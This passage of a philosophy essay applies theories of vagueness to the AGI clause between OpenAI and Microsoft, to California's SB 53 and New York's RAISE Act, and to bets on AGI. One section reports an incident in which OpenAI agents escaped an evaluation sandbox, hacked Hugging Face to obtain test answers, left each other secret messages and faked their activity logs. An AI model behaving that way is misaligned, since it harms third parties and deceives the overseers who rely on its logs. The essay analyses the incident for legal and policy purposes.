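A supervaluationist thinks that the experts had no further fact to find once they knew that System B was a borderline case. By verifying the declaration, they gave "AGI" a more exact meaning in this contract, on which the minimum is 168 or lower. They could still make mistakes, such as miscounting the projects or verifying a system that completed only 60, which is not an AGI on any admissible precisification. Microsoft could also argue that they made a mistake about System B, since to verify something normally means to confirm that it is true, and "System B is an AGI" is not true.

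This argument would have the same practical result under either theory. If verifying means confirming a truth, panellists who hold either theory vote against System B, just as the editor could keep System B out of the entry on AGI under either. OpenAI keeps paying, and only the panellists' reasons differ, which is result (b).

On a degree theory, the panel has to work out how true the declaration is, which it could get wrong, and then someone has to decide whether a degree of truth of 0.68 is enough. On Shapiro's contextualism, the verdict depends on whether its audience accepts it, and Microsoft has a strong reason not to. On Fara's version, the verdict depends on the speakers' purposes, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposite purposes.

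The companies could have given the panel an instruction that leads to different answers on different theories, like the rule "give the answer that is more likely to be true" in the case of the raves. An epistemicist who thinks that the minimum is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200 gives System B a 68 percent chance of being an AGI, so she verifies. (Weber would question the equal chances, and an epistemicist who thinks the higher numbers are more likely may refuse.) A supervaluationist who is sure that System B is a borderline case refuses. OpenAI therefore stops paying under epistemicism but not under supervaluationism, which is result (a).

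A convergence theorist can answer that a sensible supervaluationist would not take the instruction so literally, and would ask whether System B is an AGI on most precisifications. It is one on 68 out of 100, so her verdict matches the epistemicist's, but only because she has replaced a question about what is likely with a question about how many precisifications agree. The companies might have meant either question.

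### Five panellists

The members of a real panel would probably hesitate in different places. Suppose that each of five panellists has settled on one precisification:

| Panellist | Minimum for an AGI | Verdict on System B | When the system first reaches the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 121 projects | AGI | February |
| Q | 140 | AGI | June |
| R | 155 | AGI | September |
| S | 170 | Not AGI | December |
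| T | 190 | Not AGI | April of the next year |

The panel needs a way to combine five verdicts into one. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) treat theories of vagueness as answers to a very similar problem: how the truth of a sentence depends on its truth under each precisification. They use judgment-aggregation theory, the mathematics of combining several sets of judgments on connected questions.

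If the panel needs unanimity, it can neither affirm nor deny that System B is an AGI, though all five panellists agree that it either is or is not one. Supervaluationism has this structure. If a majority is enough, System B is an AGI by three votes to two. If one member decides alone, the answer is yes if that member is Q and no if it is S. List and colleagues think this last arrangement has the structure of epistemicism, with the hidden boundary as the one precisification that counts.

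The choice of rule could be worth billions of dollars. Suppose OpenAI takes in $4 billion a month, Microsoft's 20 percent share is $800 million, and the panel votes on each monthly version. Suppose also that a majority first votes "AGI" in September, when the system completes 158 projects and passes R's minimum, and that all five members do so only the following April, when it completes 193. Microsoft would then receive $5.6 billion more under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule, because its payments would last seven months longer.

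A unanimity rule also needs a default for when the panel is divided. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI pays until the panel verifies AGI, so under a unanimity rule, payments would continue until April if the panel were divided. The companies could instead have agreed that a declaration stands unless the panel unanimously rejects it. OpenAI could then have stopped paying in February, because P alone would have blocked the rejection. The two defaults differ by fourteen months and $11.2 billion, and supervaluationism gives no reason to prefer either.

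List and colleagues ask which ways of combining verdicts meet five conditions:

- The method gives a result whatever the precisifications say, provided each is consistent and leaves no gaps.
- Whatever follows logically from sentences that are true overall is also true overall.
- If all precisifications agree about every sentence, their shared verdicts stand.
- Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on what the precisifications say about that sentence.
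- Every precisification can make a difference in some circumstances.

They prove that only the supervaluationist method, unanimity, meets all five conditions. If we also require every sentence to be either true or false, and never both, no method does. Dropping the fifth condition allows some methods again, but in each of them a single precisification decides every question. Researchers originally stated this result for groups that must reach joint conclusions, such as courts and expert panels. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about the limits of voting follows from it.

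Majority voting fails because it can produce contradictions. Suppose the panel considers the two parts of the charter's definition separately. P thinks System B is highly autonomous and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Q and R think it is highly autonomous but doesn't outperform humans. S and T think it outperforms humans but isn't highly autonomous. The panel votes three to two that System B is highly autonomous, three to two that it outperforms humans, and four to one that it doesn't meet both conditions.

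The same opinions therefore lead to verification if the panel votes on each part and draws its conclusion from the results, and to refusal if it votes on the whole. No theory of vagueness would settle which method the panel should use, so the companies would need a procedural rule. The problem cannot arise when all the cut-offs lie on one scale, as in the table, because the majority then always sides with R, the middle panellist. List and colleagues call the single-scale condition very demanding, and AI systems with uneven abilities seem unlikely to meet it.

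A panel's voting rule does not show which theory of vagueness is correct. Two companies might choose majority voting just to get an answer, even if supervaluationism is the right account of "AGI". The match with epistemicism is also looser than the match with supervaluationism. Williamson thinks that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but he need not describe this as giving one precisification all the votes. List and colleagues also point out that the theorem about a single decisive precisification does not hold if there are infinitely many precisifications.

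### Resolution by fiat

A panel that found System B to be a borderline case might think it could simply decide. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a decision like this can answer the question itself. She thinks it is indeterminate whether Herbert, a borderline bald man, is bald, but that we can resolve the matter by stipulating that he is or that he isn't, even by flipping a coin. If two people make opposite stipulations, she thinks they hardly disagree.

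Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, accepts that we can decide by fiat how to treat Herbert, but distinguishes this from the question of whether he is bald. On Zeller's reading of Chang, a stipulation answers that question only if it provides a reason that defeats all opposing reasons and concerns Herbert's relation to the word "bald". A prize for calling him bald would therefore not count.

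Stipulations can sometimes provide such a reason. If a ball lands exactly on the goal line, the rules don't cover this, and the person in charge of the rules declares it a goal, then it is a goal. But nobody is in charge of the word "bald". An arbitrary decision might also work where there is no reason either way, which seems to be how Chang thinks of borderline cases. Zeller argues that borderline cases have reasons on both sides, because Herbert resembles both men who are clearly bald and men who clearly aren't. Each resemblance is a reason, and both reasons remain after the coin toss.

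Zeller cites experiments like Raffman's, in which earlier or neighbouring cases changed how people classified a borderline one. These results suggest that similarity guides speakers. Zeller's argument also requires that similarity ought to guide them, which is less clear.

Chang also denies that counting precisifications would give a panel the right kind of reason. She calls this a sort of "majority rule" that has nothing to do with how the word "bald" relates to Herbert. Zeller agrees with Keefe that supervaluationists can use proportions of precisifications to say that one borderline case is closer to being bald than another.

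An expert panel is in a better position than somebody looking at Herbert, because OpenAI and Microsoft gave it the authority to decide whether a system is an AGI for the purposes of their revenue share. So even if Zeller is right, the panel's verdict can settle that question for System B. It can't settle whether System B is an AGI in anyone else's sense, but no payment depends on that. OpenAI would therefore stop paying on the same day whether Chang or Zeller is right.

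Chang and Zeller would disagree about how the panel should work. On Chang's view, the experts could toss a coin once they knew the case was borderline. On Zeller's view, the software that System B writes and the music it can't transcribe would still be reasons, and a coin toss would ignore them. A court would probably also object to a coin toss, simply because the companies had asked for expert judgement.

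### When AGI began

The revenue share ends when the panel verifies the declaration, so nobody needs to know when AGI began. Microsoft's exclusive rights are less straightforward because, under the October 2025 announcement, they last until AGI. Suppose OpenAI had let another cloud company offer its models in August, when its system completed 153 projects, and Microsoft had sued. OpenAI might reply that AGI had already arrived.

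An epistemicist thinks AGI arrived in one particular month, which was June if the minimum is 143. A supervaluationist who accepts the panel's verdict on System B can say that AGI had arrived by November, but cannot say of any particular month that AGI arrived then. A degree theorist thinks AGI arrived gradually, and that "this system is an AGI" was true to degree 0.18 in January, 0.53 in August and 0.68 in November. On Shapiro's contextualism, once the companies have accepted the panel's verdict, they may be able to say correctly that the August system was an AGI too, even if nobody could have correctly said so in August. The court would then have to choose between the standards of August and those of January.

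The difference probably wouldn't matter in court, even though exclusive rights can be worth billions. A judge would probably read "until AGI" together with the rest of the contract and conclude that exclusivity lasted until the panel verified AGI. If she took the words literally, the outcome would depend on the burden of proof, which normally falls on the party claiming that a duty has ended, here OpenAI. OpenAI could not prove that AGI had arrived by August, because on epistemicism nobody can know that, and on supervaluationism it isn't true. A degree theorist might accept a degree of truth of 0.53, but only after adding a rule that anything above a half is enough. If the burden were on Microsoft instead, Microsoft would lose for the same reasons.

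### What a court could correct

Microsoft might also have asked a court to overturn the panel's verdict. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement expert determination: the parties agree in advance to accept an expert's answer to a technical question. Courts in England and the United States generally enforce such answers even if they are wrong, but may step in if there was fraud or bias, or if the expert departed from the instructions. English judges often say that an answer stands if the expert answered the right question wrongly, but not if the expert answered the wrong question.

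Pointing out that the panel's verdict may be false would not help Microsoft, because the judge couldn't know whether it was, and a mistake alone would usually not be enough to overturn it. If the panel verified a system that completed only 60 projects, the judge might infer, on any of the theories of vagueness, that the panel had answered some other question.

Microsoft's lawyers might do better arguing that the panel misunderstood the contract. Some American courts leave facts to the expert but decide for themselves what a contract means. On supervaluationism, the panel gave "AGI" a more exact meaning, which seems like a judge's job. On epistemicism, it was looking for a fact, as an expert would, but the fact was about where the boundary of a word's meaning lies. Neither theory fits the legal distinction well, and a judge would be more likely to ask what the companies had asked the panel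 to decide. They had asked it to verify whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the judge would probably let the verdict stand.

Before October 2025 there was no panel to defer to, and the main check on OpenAI would probably have been the duty of good faith. In American law, a party with discretion under a contract must generally use it honestly, and not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. If the board had declared System B to be an AGI, a supervaluationist would have said that the board had asserted something that was not true, and an epistemicist that it had asserted something it could not know. A court would have cared more about evidence of the board's motives, such as emails in which directors discussed how to get out of the deal with Microsoft.

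Either company could also have argued that "AGI" was too indefinite to enforce. The American test is roughly whether the terms are certain enough for a court to tell when a party has broken the contract and what remedy to give. Courts enforce contracts even though almost every word in them has borderline cases, so a lawyer would have needed more than the supervaluationist claim that in such cases there is no fact about whether the condition has been met. The October 2025 terms would have been easier to defend than those of 2023, because the panel gave the companies a neutral way to settle whether the condition had been met. If a court had struck out the AGI condition, Microsoft's rights to research methods would still have ended at the end of 2030. OpenAI had announced no such date for the revenue share, so the court would have had to work out how long OpenAI should keep paying.

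## Safety laws with vague thresholds

When the word "AGI" became a problem, OpenAI and Microsoft could replace it with dates, but a company can't rewrite a statute it has to obey. California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report dangerous events to the state. The laws define these events partly with numbers and partly with vague words.

### Numbers and vague words in SB 53

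California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will make a "material" contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without "meaningful human oversight", or evade the control of its developer or user.

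Developers must report any "critical safety incident", and four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and thereby "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

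| Term in SB 53 | Exact part | Vague part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | Training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning | "Broad data set", "wide range of distinctive tasks" |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | The "control" that makes another company an affiliate |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "expert-level", "meaningful" |
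| Critical safety incident | Only the figures for catastrophic risk | "Loss of control", "deceptive techniques", "materially increased" |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or limb | "Imminent", "discovering" |

The numerical thresholds are only as exact as the words that define what they count. Suppose a model disrupts the ventilation in a hospital on two consecutive nights and seriously injures 30 people each night. The 60 injuries exceed the limit if the two nights count as a single incident, but if they count as two incidents, neither exceeds it.

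Legislators can deal with some borderline cases in advance. For example, a fall in a company's share price is arguably a loss of property, but an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists a rule that a loss in the value of equity does not count as one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a section headed "Loss of equity". California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update some definitions, with a preference for simple ones that outsiders can verify. But this review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which already contain numbers.

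When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois now define "critical safety incident" identically. So New York's law became more specific but has the same borderline cases as California's.

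New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways that bear on borderline cases. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and those rules could presumably make some of the vague terms more exact.

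### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested California's definitions. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. To measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. It said the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related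 to hacking tests.

Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage seems to have been small, so only the clause about deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena take it one condition at a time:

- **Deceptive techniques.** The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but they may also have just used every available means to solve the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.
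- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think that this condition was arguably met.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They think this is the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is a long way from a catastrophe.

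They conclude that it is "far from clear" whether the three state laws would cover the incident.

Some of this uncertainty came from missing facts. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log is much closer to a clear case of a deceptive technique than breaking out of a sandbox is.

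More facts might not settle whether the break-in demonstrated "materially increased" risk. The lack of injuries is weaker evidence than Arnold and Llerena suggest, because an event can demonstrate a risk without causing the harm. The agents also did two of the three things on the list for catastrophic risk, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evading their developer's control. But these acts don't establish how likely such agents are to cause a billion dollars of damage, or how much that chance must rise to count as a "material" increase.

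Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also concluded that the hack was not reportable, but it overstates the law's limits. It says the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which omits the clause about deception. It also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is only for evaluations designed to elicit deception.

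KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily and told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleged a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The court may therefore never have to decide whether the break-in was a critical safety incident.

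### Soames's argument from delegation

Suppose the break-in is a borderline case of a critical safety incident and a court does have to decide. Soames (2012) gives the best argument that the judge's theory of vagueness would matter, in *Vagueness and the Law*. Lawmakers often choose vague words on purpose, to leave hard cases to officials who will know more about them. Soames argues that this makes sense if borderline cases have no answer yet, but not if epistemicism is true.

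His example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which he borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One town adopts it because cars and motorcycles pollute the park. Another adopts the same rule because the paths are crowded and people have been hurt in collisions. A judge in each town must decide whether the rule covers skateboards, which are borderline vehicles.

Soames's own theory combines truth-value gaps with contextualism. On this theory, the word "vehicle" is only partly defined, so there is no fact about whether a skateboard is one, and speakers can extend the word either way to suit their purposes. He also assumes that judges must apply the existing law where it settles a case and otherwise further the lawmakers' purpose. Since the law doesn't settle whether skateboards are vehicles, the first town should allow them because they don't pollute, and the second should ban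 them because they make crowded paths more dangerous.

For an epistemicist, the existing law already covers skateboards or it doesn't. Soames thinks a judge who cannot know whether it does should give skateboards the status they most probably have already. He thinks skateboards are more like clear vehicles than clear non-vehicles, so the judge should ban them in both towns. The towns' reasons for adopting the rule then make no difference, and they gain nothing by leaving the decision to a judge.

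The same argument could affect OpenAI. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature says that incident reports help the government respond to emerging advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. A judge who thinks that the definition gives no answer about the break-in could therefore decide that OpenAI had to report it. An epistemicist who follows Soames's rule would first estimate where the boundary probably lies. She might conclude that the break-in probably fell outside the definition, because three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The choice of theory would then change the recommended act, which is result (a).

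But the lawmakers' purpose may not be that clear. SB 53 was a compromise after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, and the legislators may have kept the definition narrow because they wanted few reports. Soames (2010) accepts in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation* that lawmakers often have no single purpose, and says that judges then play a larger part in making the law.

### Three replies

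Silk replies that an epistemicist judge can also consider the towns' purposes. Epistemicists think that how people use a word fixes its boundary, and lawmakers' reasons for using it may be part of that use. If so, one town's worry about collisions is evidence that its rule covers skateboards, and the other town's worry about pollution is evidence that its rule does not.

This reply may not always produce the same rulings as Soames's theory. On his theory the purpose decides the case by itself, while for Silk's epistemicist it has to outweigh her other evidence. Suppose that, before considering purpose, she thinks it 70 percent likely that the rule covers skateboards. She then learns that the town was worried about pollution, and thinks the town was half as likely to have this worry if the rule covers skateboards as if it doesn't. Her odds fall from 70:30 to 35:30, so she is still 54 percent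 confident that the rule covers them, and she bans them. If she thinks the worry only a quarter as likely, her confidence falls to 37 percent, and she allows them.

Weber doubts that the epistemicist has a probability to start from. Bicycles may be more like clear vehicles than skateboards are, but they might still resemble clear non-vehicles more than clear vehicles. To say how close bicycles are to being clear vehicles, we would need to know where the borderline range begins and ends, and its edges are vague too. If Weber is right, telling the judge to choose the most probable answer doesn't help her, and she can consider what the town was trying to achieve, as Soames wants.

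Silk's reply or Weber's might help an epistemicist, but she can't easily use both. Silk needs evidence that makes one position of the boundary more probable than another, and Weber denies that we have much of it. The main weakness in Soames's argument may be his rule that a judge must choose the most probable status. An epistemicist can reject this rule and accept that judges may use their discretion whenever nobody can know the answer.

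Asgeirsson (2016), in *Can Legal Practice Adjudicate Between Theories of Vagueness?*, objects to a different assumption, that the law is the same as what its text communicates. The two can differ, as when courts require a guilty mind for a crime even though the statute doesn't mention one, which they often do. So even if the word "vehicle" has a hidden boundary, the law about vehicles in the park need not have the same boundary. Asgeirsson doesn't claim to have vindicated epistemicism, though. According to Silk, he grants that legal practice counts against it to some degree, and his own account of legal content assumes a theory on which borderline cases are undefined.

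An older observation by Soames also weakens the argument. His 2010 paper discusses Timothy Endicott's example of an English statute that makes it an offence to neglect a child. Lawmakers gain a lot by leaving the word "neglect" to courts and social workers, but Soames thinks much of the gain has little to do with borderline cases. The word covers food, safety, schooling, medical care and affection, and only somebody close to the family can weigh them together, even when the neglect is obvious. "Loss of control" of an AI model is similar, since somebody has to find out what the agents did, how long it took to stop them and what might have happened. An epistemicist can explain why legislators would leave that to an official with access to the logs.

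Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), like Soames, connect theories of vagueness with policy. Their paper *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* links different readings of vagueness to different approaches to AI safety. Roughly, someone who thinks vagueness is missing knowledge may look for better models and measurements, while someone who thinks the relevant terms or values are unsettled will see more need for public deliberation. The pairings seem natural, but the theories don't require them. According to Williamson's epistemicism, no measurement can reveal the boundary of a vague word, so an epistemicist has as much reason as anyone to ask the public where to draw a line.

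### Judges who say what they don't know

The epistemicist judge still has to announce a ruling, and Sorensen would accuse her of insincerity if the case is borderline. The same charge would apply to Snow if the Hugging Face break-in is borderline and Snow meant literally that it fell below the threshold. In that case, epistemicism implies that Snow's statement may be true but that he couldn't have known it, while supervaluationism implies that it is not true.

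A judge has better defences than Snow. On Soames's theory, a court with authority over the rule can make "skateboards are vehicles" true by ruling that they are. Silk describes how an epistemicist could accept something similar if the ruling changes the meaning of "vehicle" in the law, so that the judge's sentence is true once she has ruled. An official at a hearing normally has no such authority, but on any of the theories he can sincerely say that the state has no clear grounds to demand a report. Many legal rules for doubtful cases allow judges to speak in the same way.

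### Rules for doubtful cases

Lenity is the rule that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. SB 53 imposes civil penalties, but if a court applied a similar rule to a developer that hadn't reported an incident, it would resolve doubts about the law in the developer's favour. OpenAI used nearly the opposite rule for its model Astra. According to Reuters, the company said in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its ranking of cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on Astra where that work didn't meet stronger controls.

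Each theory has its own way of stating these two rules:

| Theory | Lenity: punish only if | "Cannot rule out": restrict unless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervaluationism | The term applies on every admissible precisification | It applies on none |
| Epistemicism | We can know that the term applies | We can know that it doesn't |
| Degree theory | It is true to degree 1 that the term applies | It is true to degree 0 |
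| Contextualism | The term applies in every context a reasonable reader might have been in | It applies in none of them |

If an incident is a borderline case, nobody may punish the developer for not reporting it. If a model is a borderline case of "Critical", the company must restrict it. The choice among theories of vagueness doesn't affect either result, at least when everybody agrees that the case is borderline.

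A safety rule must be worded carefully to settle what happens to borderline models. "Restrict the model unless it is true that it is not Critical" and "restrict the model unless it is not true that it is Critical" sound almost the same, and for an epistemicist they are equivalent. For a supervaluationist, neither "it is Critical" nor "it is not Critical" is true of a borderline model, so she would restrict the model under the first rule and release it under the second.

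OpenAI was probably worried mainly about missing facts, since it didn't yet know what Astra could do. But missing facts and vague wording can occur together. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, describes a Critical model partly as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" "hardened" systems, and both words are vague. It is also easy to mistake a failure to rule out that a model has reached a threshold for a finding that it has. On 25 August, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra had hit a critical safety threshold, when OpenAI had only said that it couldn't rule this out. Axios reported that OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical on 1 September.

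Lenity would also limit the practical effect of a disagreement about whether a company broke the law in the past. Suppose that in 2027 a court rules that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are reportable. An epistemicist would say that OpenAI may have been breaking the law since it missed the deadline in the summer of 2026. Soames would say that the court had changed the law, so OpenAI hadn't broken it. If the court may fine only a company that could have known its duty, OpenAI pays no fine on either view, which is result (b).

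SB 53 contains a rule of this kind, though not for incident reports. It prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This could matter in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. In February a watchdog, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI's defence could therefore depend on whether its reading was reasonable rather than correct.

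The burden of proof is less helpful. In an ordinary American civil case, the state wins if its claim is more likely than not. Suppose a court applied this test not only to what the agents did but also to whether the words of the definition fit, and suppose that all three conditions in the clause about deception are borderline for the break-in. An epistemicist might give each condition a probability, and a degree theorist might give each the same number as a degree of truth:

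- the agents used deceptive techniques: 0.7;
- they did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this: 0.9;
- they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk: 0.6.

If the three are independent, the epistemicist multiplies their probabilities and gets 0.38, so the state loses. A degree theorist who follows the Łukasiewicz rules takes the lowest number, 0.6, so the state wins if more than half true is enough. Edgington's degrees behave like probabilities, so she would side with the epistemicist. A supervaluationist who is sure the case is borderline will say the definition is not true of it, so the state loses.

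This is result (a), and it would be more common with statutes that combine several vague conditions, as SB 53 does. It depends on courts applying the standard of proof to a question about what words mean, which judges normally decide. If judges continue to decide such questions, the burden of proof settles what the agents did, and the rule of lenity or the purpose of the law has to settle the rest.

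### Where does doubt begin?

Rules like lenity and "cannot rule out" apply only in doubtful cases, so someone has to say which cases are doubtful. Endicott's example of a million raves, each imperceptibly quieter than the one before, shows why this is difficult. If the judge convicts only the organisers who clearly caused serious distress, she still has to stop somewhere, perhaps at number 300,000 instead of number 500,000. The last organiser she convicts can still complain that the next one was acquitted for a rave that was only imperceptibly quieter.

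No theory of vagueness tells the judge where to stop convicting. Supervaluationists disagree about which precisifications are admissible. Epistemicists hold that there is a last organiser who clearly broke the law, but the judge can't always know whether she knows that someone broke it. Degree theorists hold that there is a last rave of degree 1, but nobody has a way to find it. Contextualists hold that the edge of the clear cases moves as the judge goes from one case to the next. Soames makes a similar point about leniency in a note to his 2010 paper. A court has to decide what counts as a clear case, and "clear case" has borderline cases too, so it can be vague whether the rule of leniency applies.

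Still, lenity does some good. It moves the arbitrary line so that a judge is less likely to punish an innocent person and more likely to acquit a guilty one. A legislator can decide which mistake is worse without a theory of vagueness. A wrongful conviction may ruin a person's life, while an unnecessary incident report makes a company do some paperwork. So "report it unless you can rule it out" may be a better rule for SB 53 than lenity, and it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in on all four theories.

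Such a rule would also have an unclear starting point. California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents and had publicly reported 27, according to IBTimes UK. These allegations are unproven, and the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents may have been as harmless as an agent opening a web page it was supposed to leave alone. If OpenAI ranked them all from least to most alarming, it would struggle to name the first one it couldn't rule out. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking instead whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. The word "unexpected", which they use for one kind of event worth reporting, is vague too, but a regulator with rulemaking power could adjust it after seeing the first few dozen reports.

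## A bet on AGI that ends in a borderline case

When a statute's wording doesn't settle a case, a court can turn to lenity or to what the legislature wanted. Two people who bet on AGI have only the wording of their bet, like the woman who promised a stranger ten dollars if the next man she saw was bald. A bet also lets us measure any disagreement, since the price someone will pay for a ticket depends on the cases in which she expects it to pay out. If bettors who agree about the future but hold different theories of vagueness would pay different prices, that is a serious problem for the convergence view.

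### Fair prices and sure losses

Suppose a ticket pays £10 if a coin lands heads. Your fair price for it is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell it. Bruno de Finetti used this idea to define credences, and Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* explains his method. You name a rate for heads, and then a bookmaker decides whether you buy or sell the ticket at that rate. If you name 0.8, he sells you the ticket for £8, although you think it is worth £5. If you name 0.2, he makes you sell it to him for £2. You can rule out both bad deals only by naming 0.5, your real credence.

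A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she prices $1 tickets on heads and on tails at 60 cents each. The bookmaker sells her both for $1.20, and she gets $1 back. If she prices them at 40 cents each, he buys both from her for 80 cents, and she has to pay out $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. De Finetti proved the general result, stated in *Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015), that a list of prices avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability function agrees with all of them.

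Philosophers disagree about what de Finetti's theorem shows, because a person whose prices would guarantee a loss can refuse to bet. One reply is that her prices commit her both to accepting the bets, since each looks fair, and to rejecting them, since together they obviously lose. The theorem also assumes that every event turns out either true or false, and a bet on AGI may not end that way.

### Three bettors who agree about the future

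Suppose that a YES ticket pays $1 if some system is an AGI by the end of 2030, and a NO ticket pays $1 if none is. Three bettors disagree only about what a borderline case is. They have the same credences, invented for this example: 0.3 that some system will clearly be an AGI by then, 0.5 that every system will clearly fall short, and 0.2 that the best one will be a borderline case like System B.

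The epistemicist thinks that even in the borderline case one of the tickets has won, though nobody will ever know which. If she thinks each ticket is equally likely to have won, she prices YES at 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 and NO at 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. If she suspects instead that "AGI" has a high cut-off, she might give the borderline system only a 0.2 chance of being an AGI, and her prices would be 0.34 and 0.66. In both cases the prices add up to 1.

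The supervaluationist thinks neither ticket's condition is true in the borderline case. If a ticket pays only when its condition is true, she prices YES at $0.30 and NO at $0.50, for a total of $0.80. Yet she would pay a dollar for a ticket on "some system is an AGI or none is", because that sentence is true on every precisification. Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic, proposed credences with this pattern in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000).

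The degree theorist thinks that in the borderline case "some system is an AGI" is true to some degree, say 0.5. If tickets pay in proportion to truth, YES and NO each pay 50 cents in that case, so she prices them at 0.40 and 0.60, as the epistemicist does. They disagree about a ticket on "some system is an AGI and none is", which the epistemicist and the supervaluationist both price at zero. If "and" takes the lower of two degrees, that sentence is half true in the borderline case, so the degree theorist prices the ticket at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

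| Bettor | YES | NO | "AGI or no AGI" | "AGI and no AGI" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemicist | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Supervaluationist, paid only on truth | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree theorist, paid in proportion to truth | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Bradley, in *Vague Chance?*, finds the same split without any bets. He imagines an urn of 70 marbles, of which 10 are clearly red, 20 are clearly orange and 40 are in between. A degree theorist who calls each in-between marble half red puts the chance of drawing a red one at 3/7. One way of treating truth-value gaps puts it at 1/7, the share that are clearly red. The degree theorist also gets a 2/7 chance of drawing a marble that is both red and orange. Bradley objects that this chance ought to be zero because a marble can't have incompatible colours, though he allows that a committed degree theorist might accept the result.

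A degree theorist can also avoid it. Łukasiewicz's logic has a second kind of "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1. Milne uses it for part of his argument in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*. It gives "AGI and no AGI" a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. With the matching "or", the degree theorist's prices are the same as the epistemicist's in all four columns. The ten-cent ticket therefore tests a rule for "and" more than the idea that truth has degrees.

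### When the prices 0.30 and 0.50 lose money

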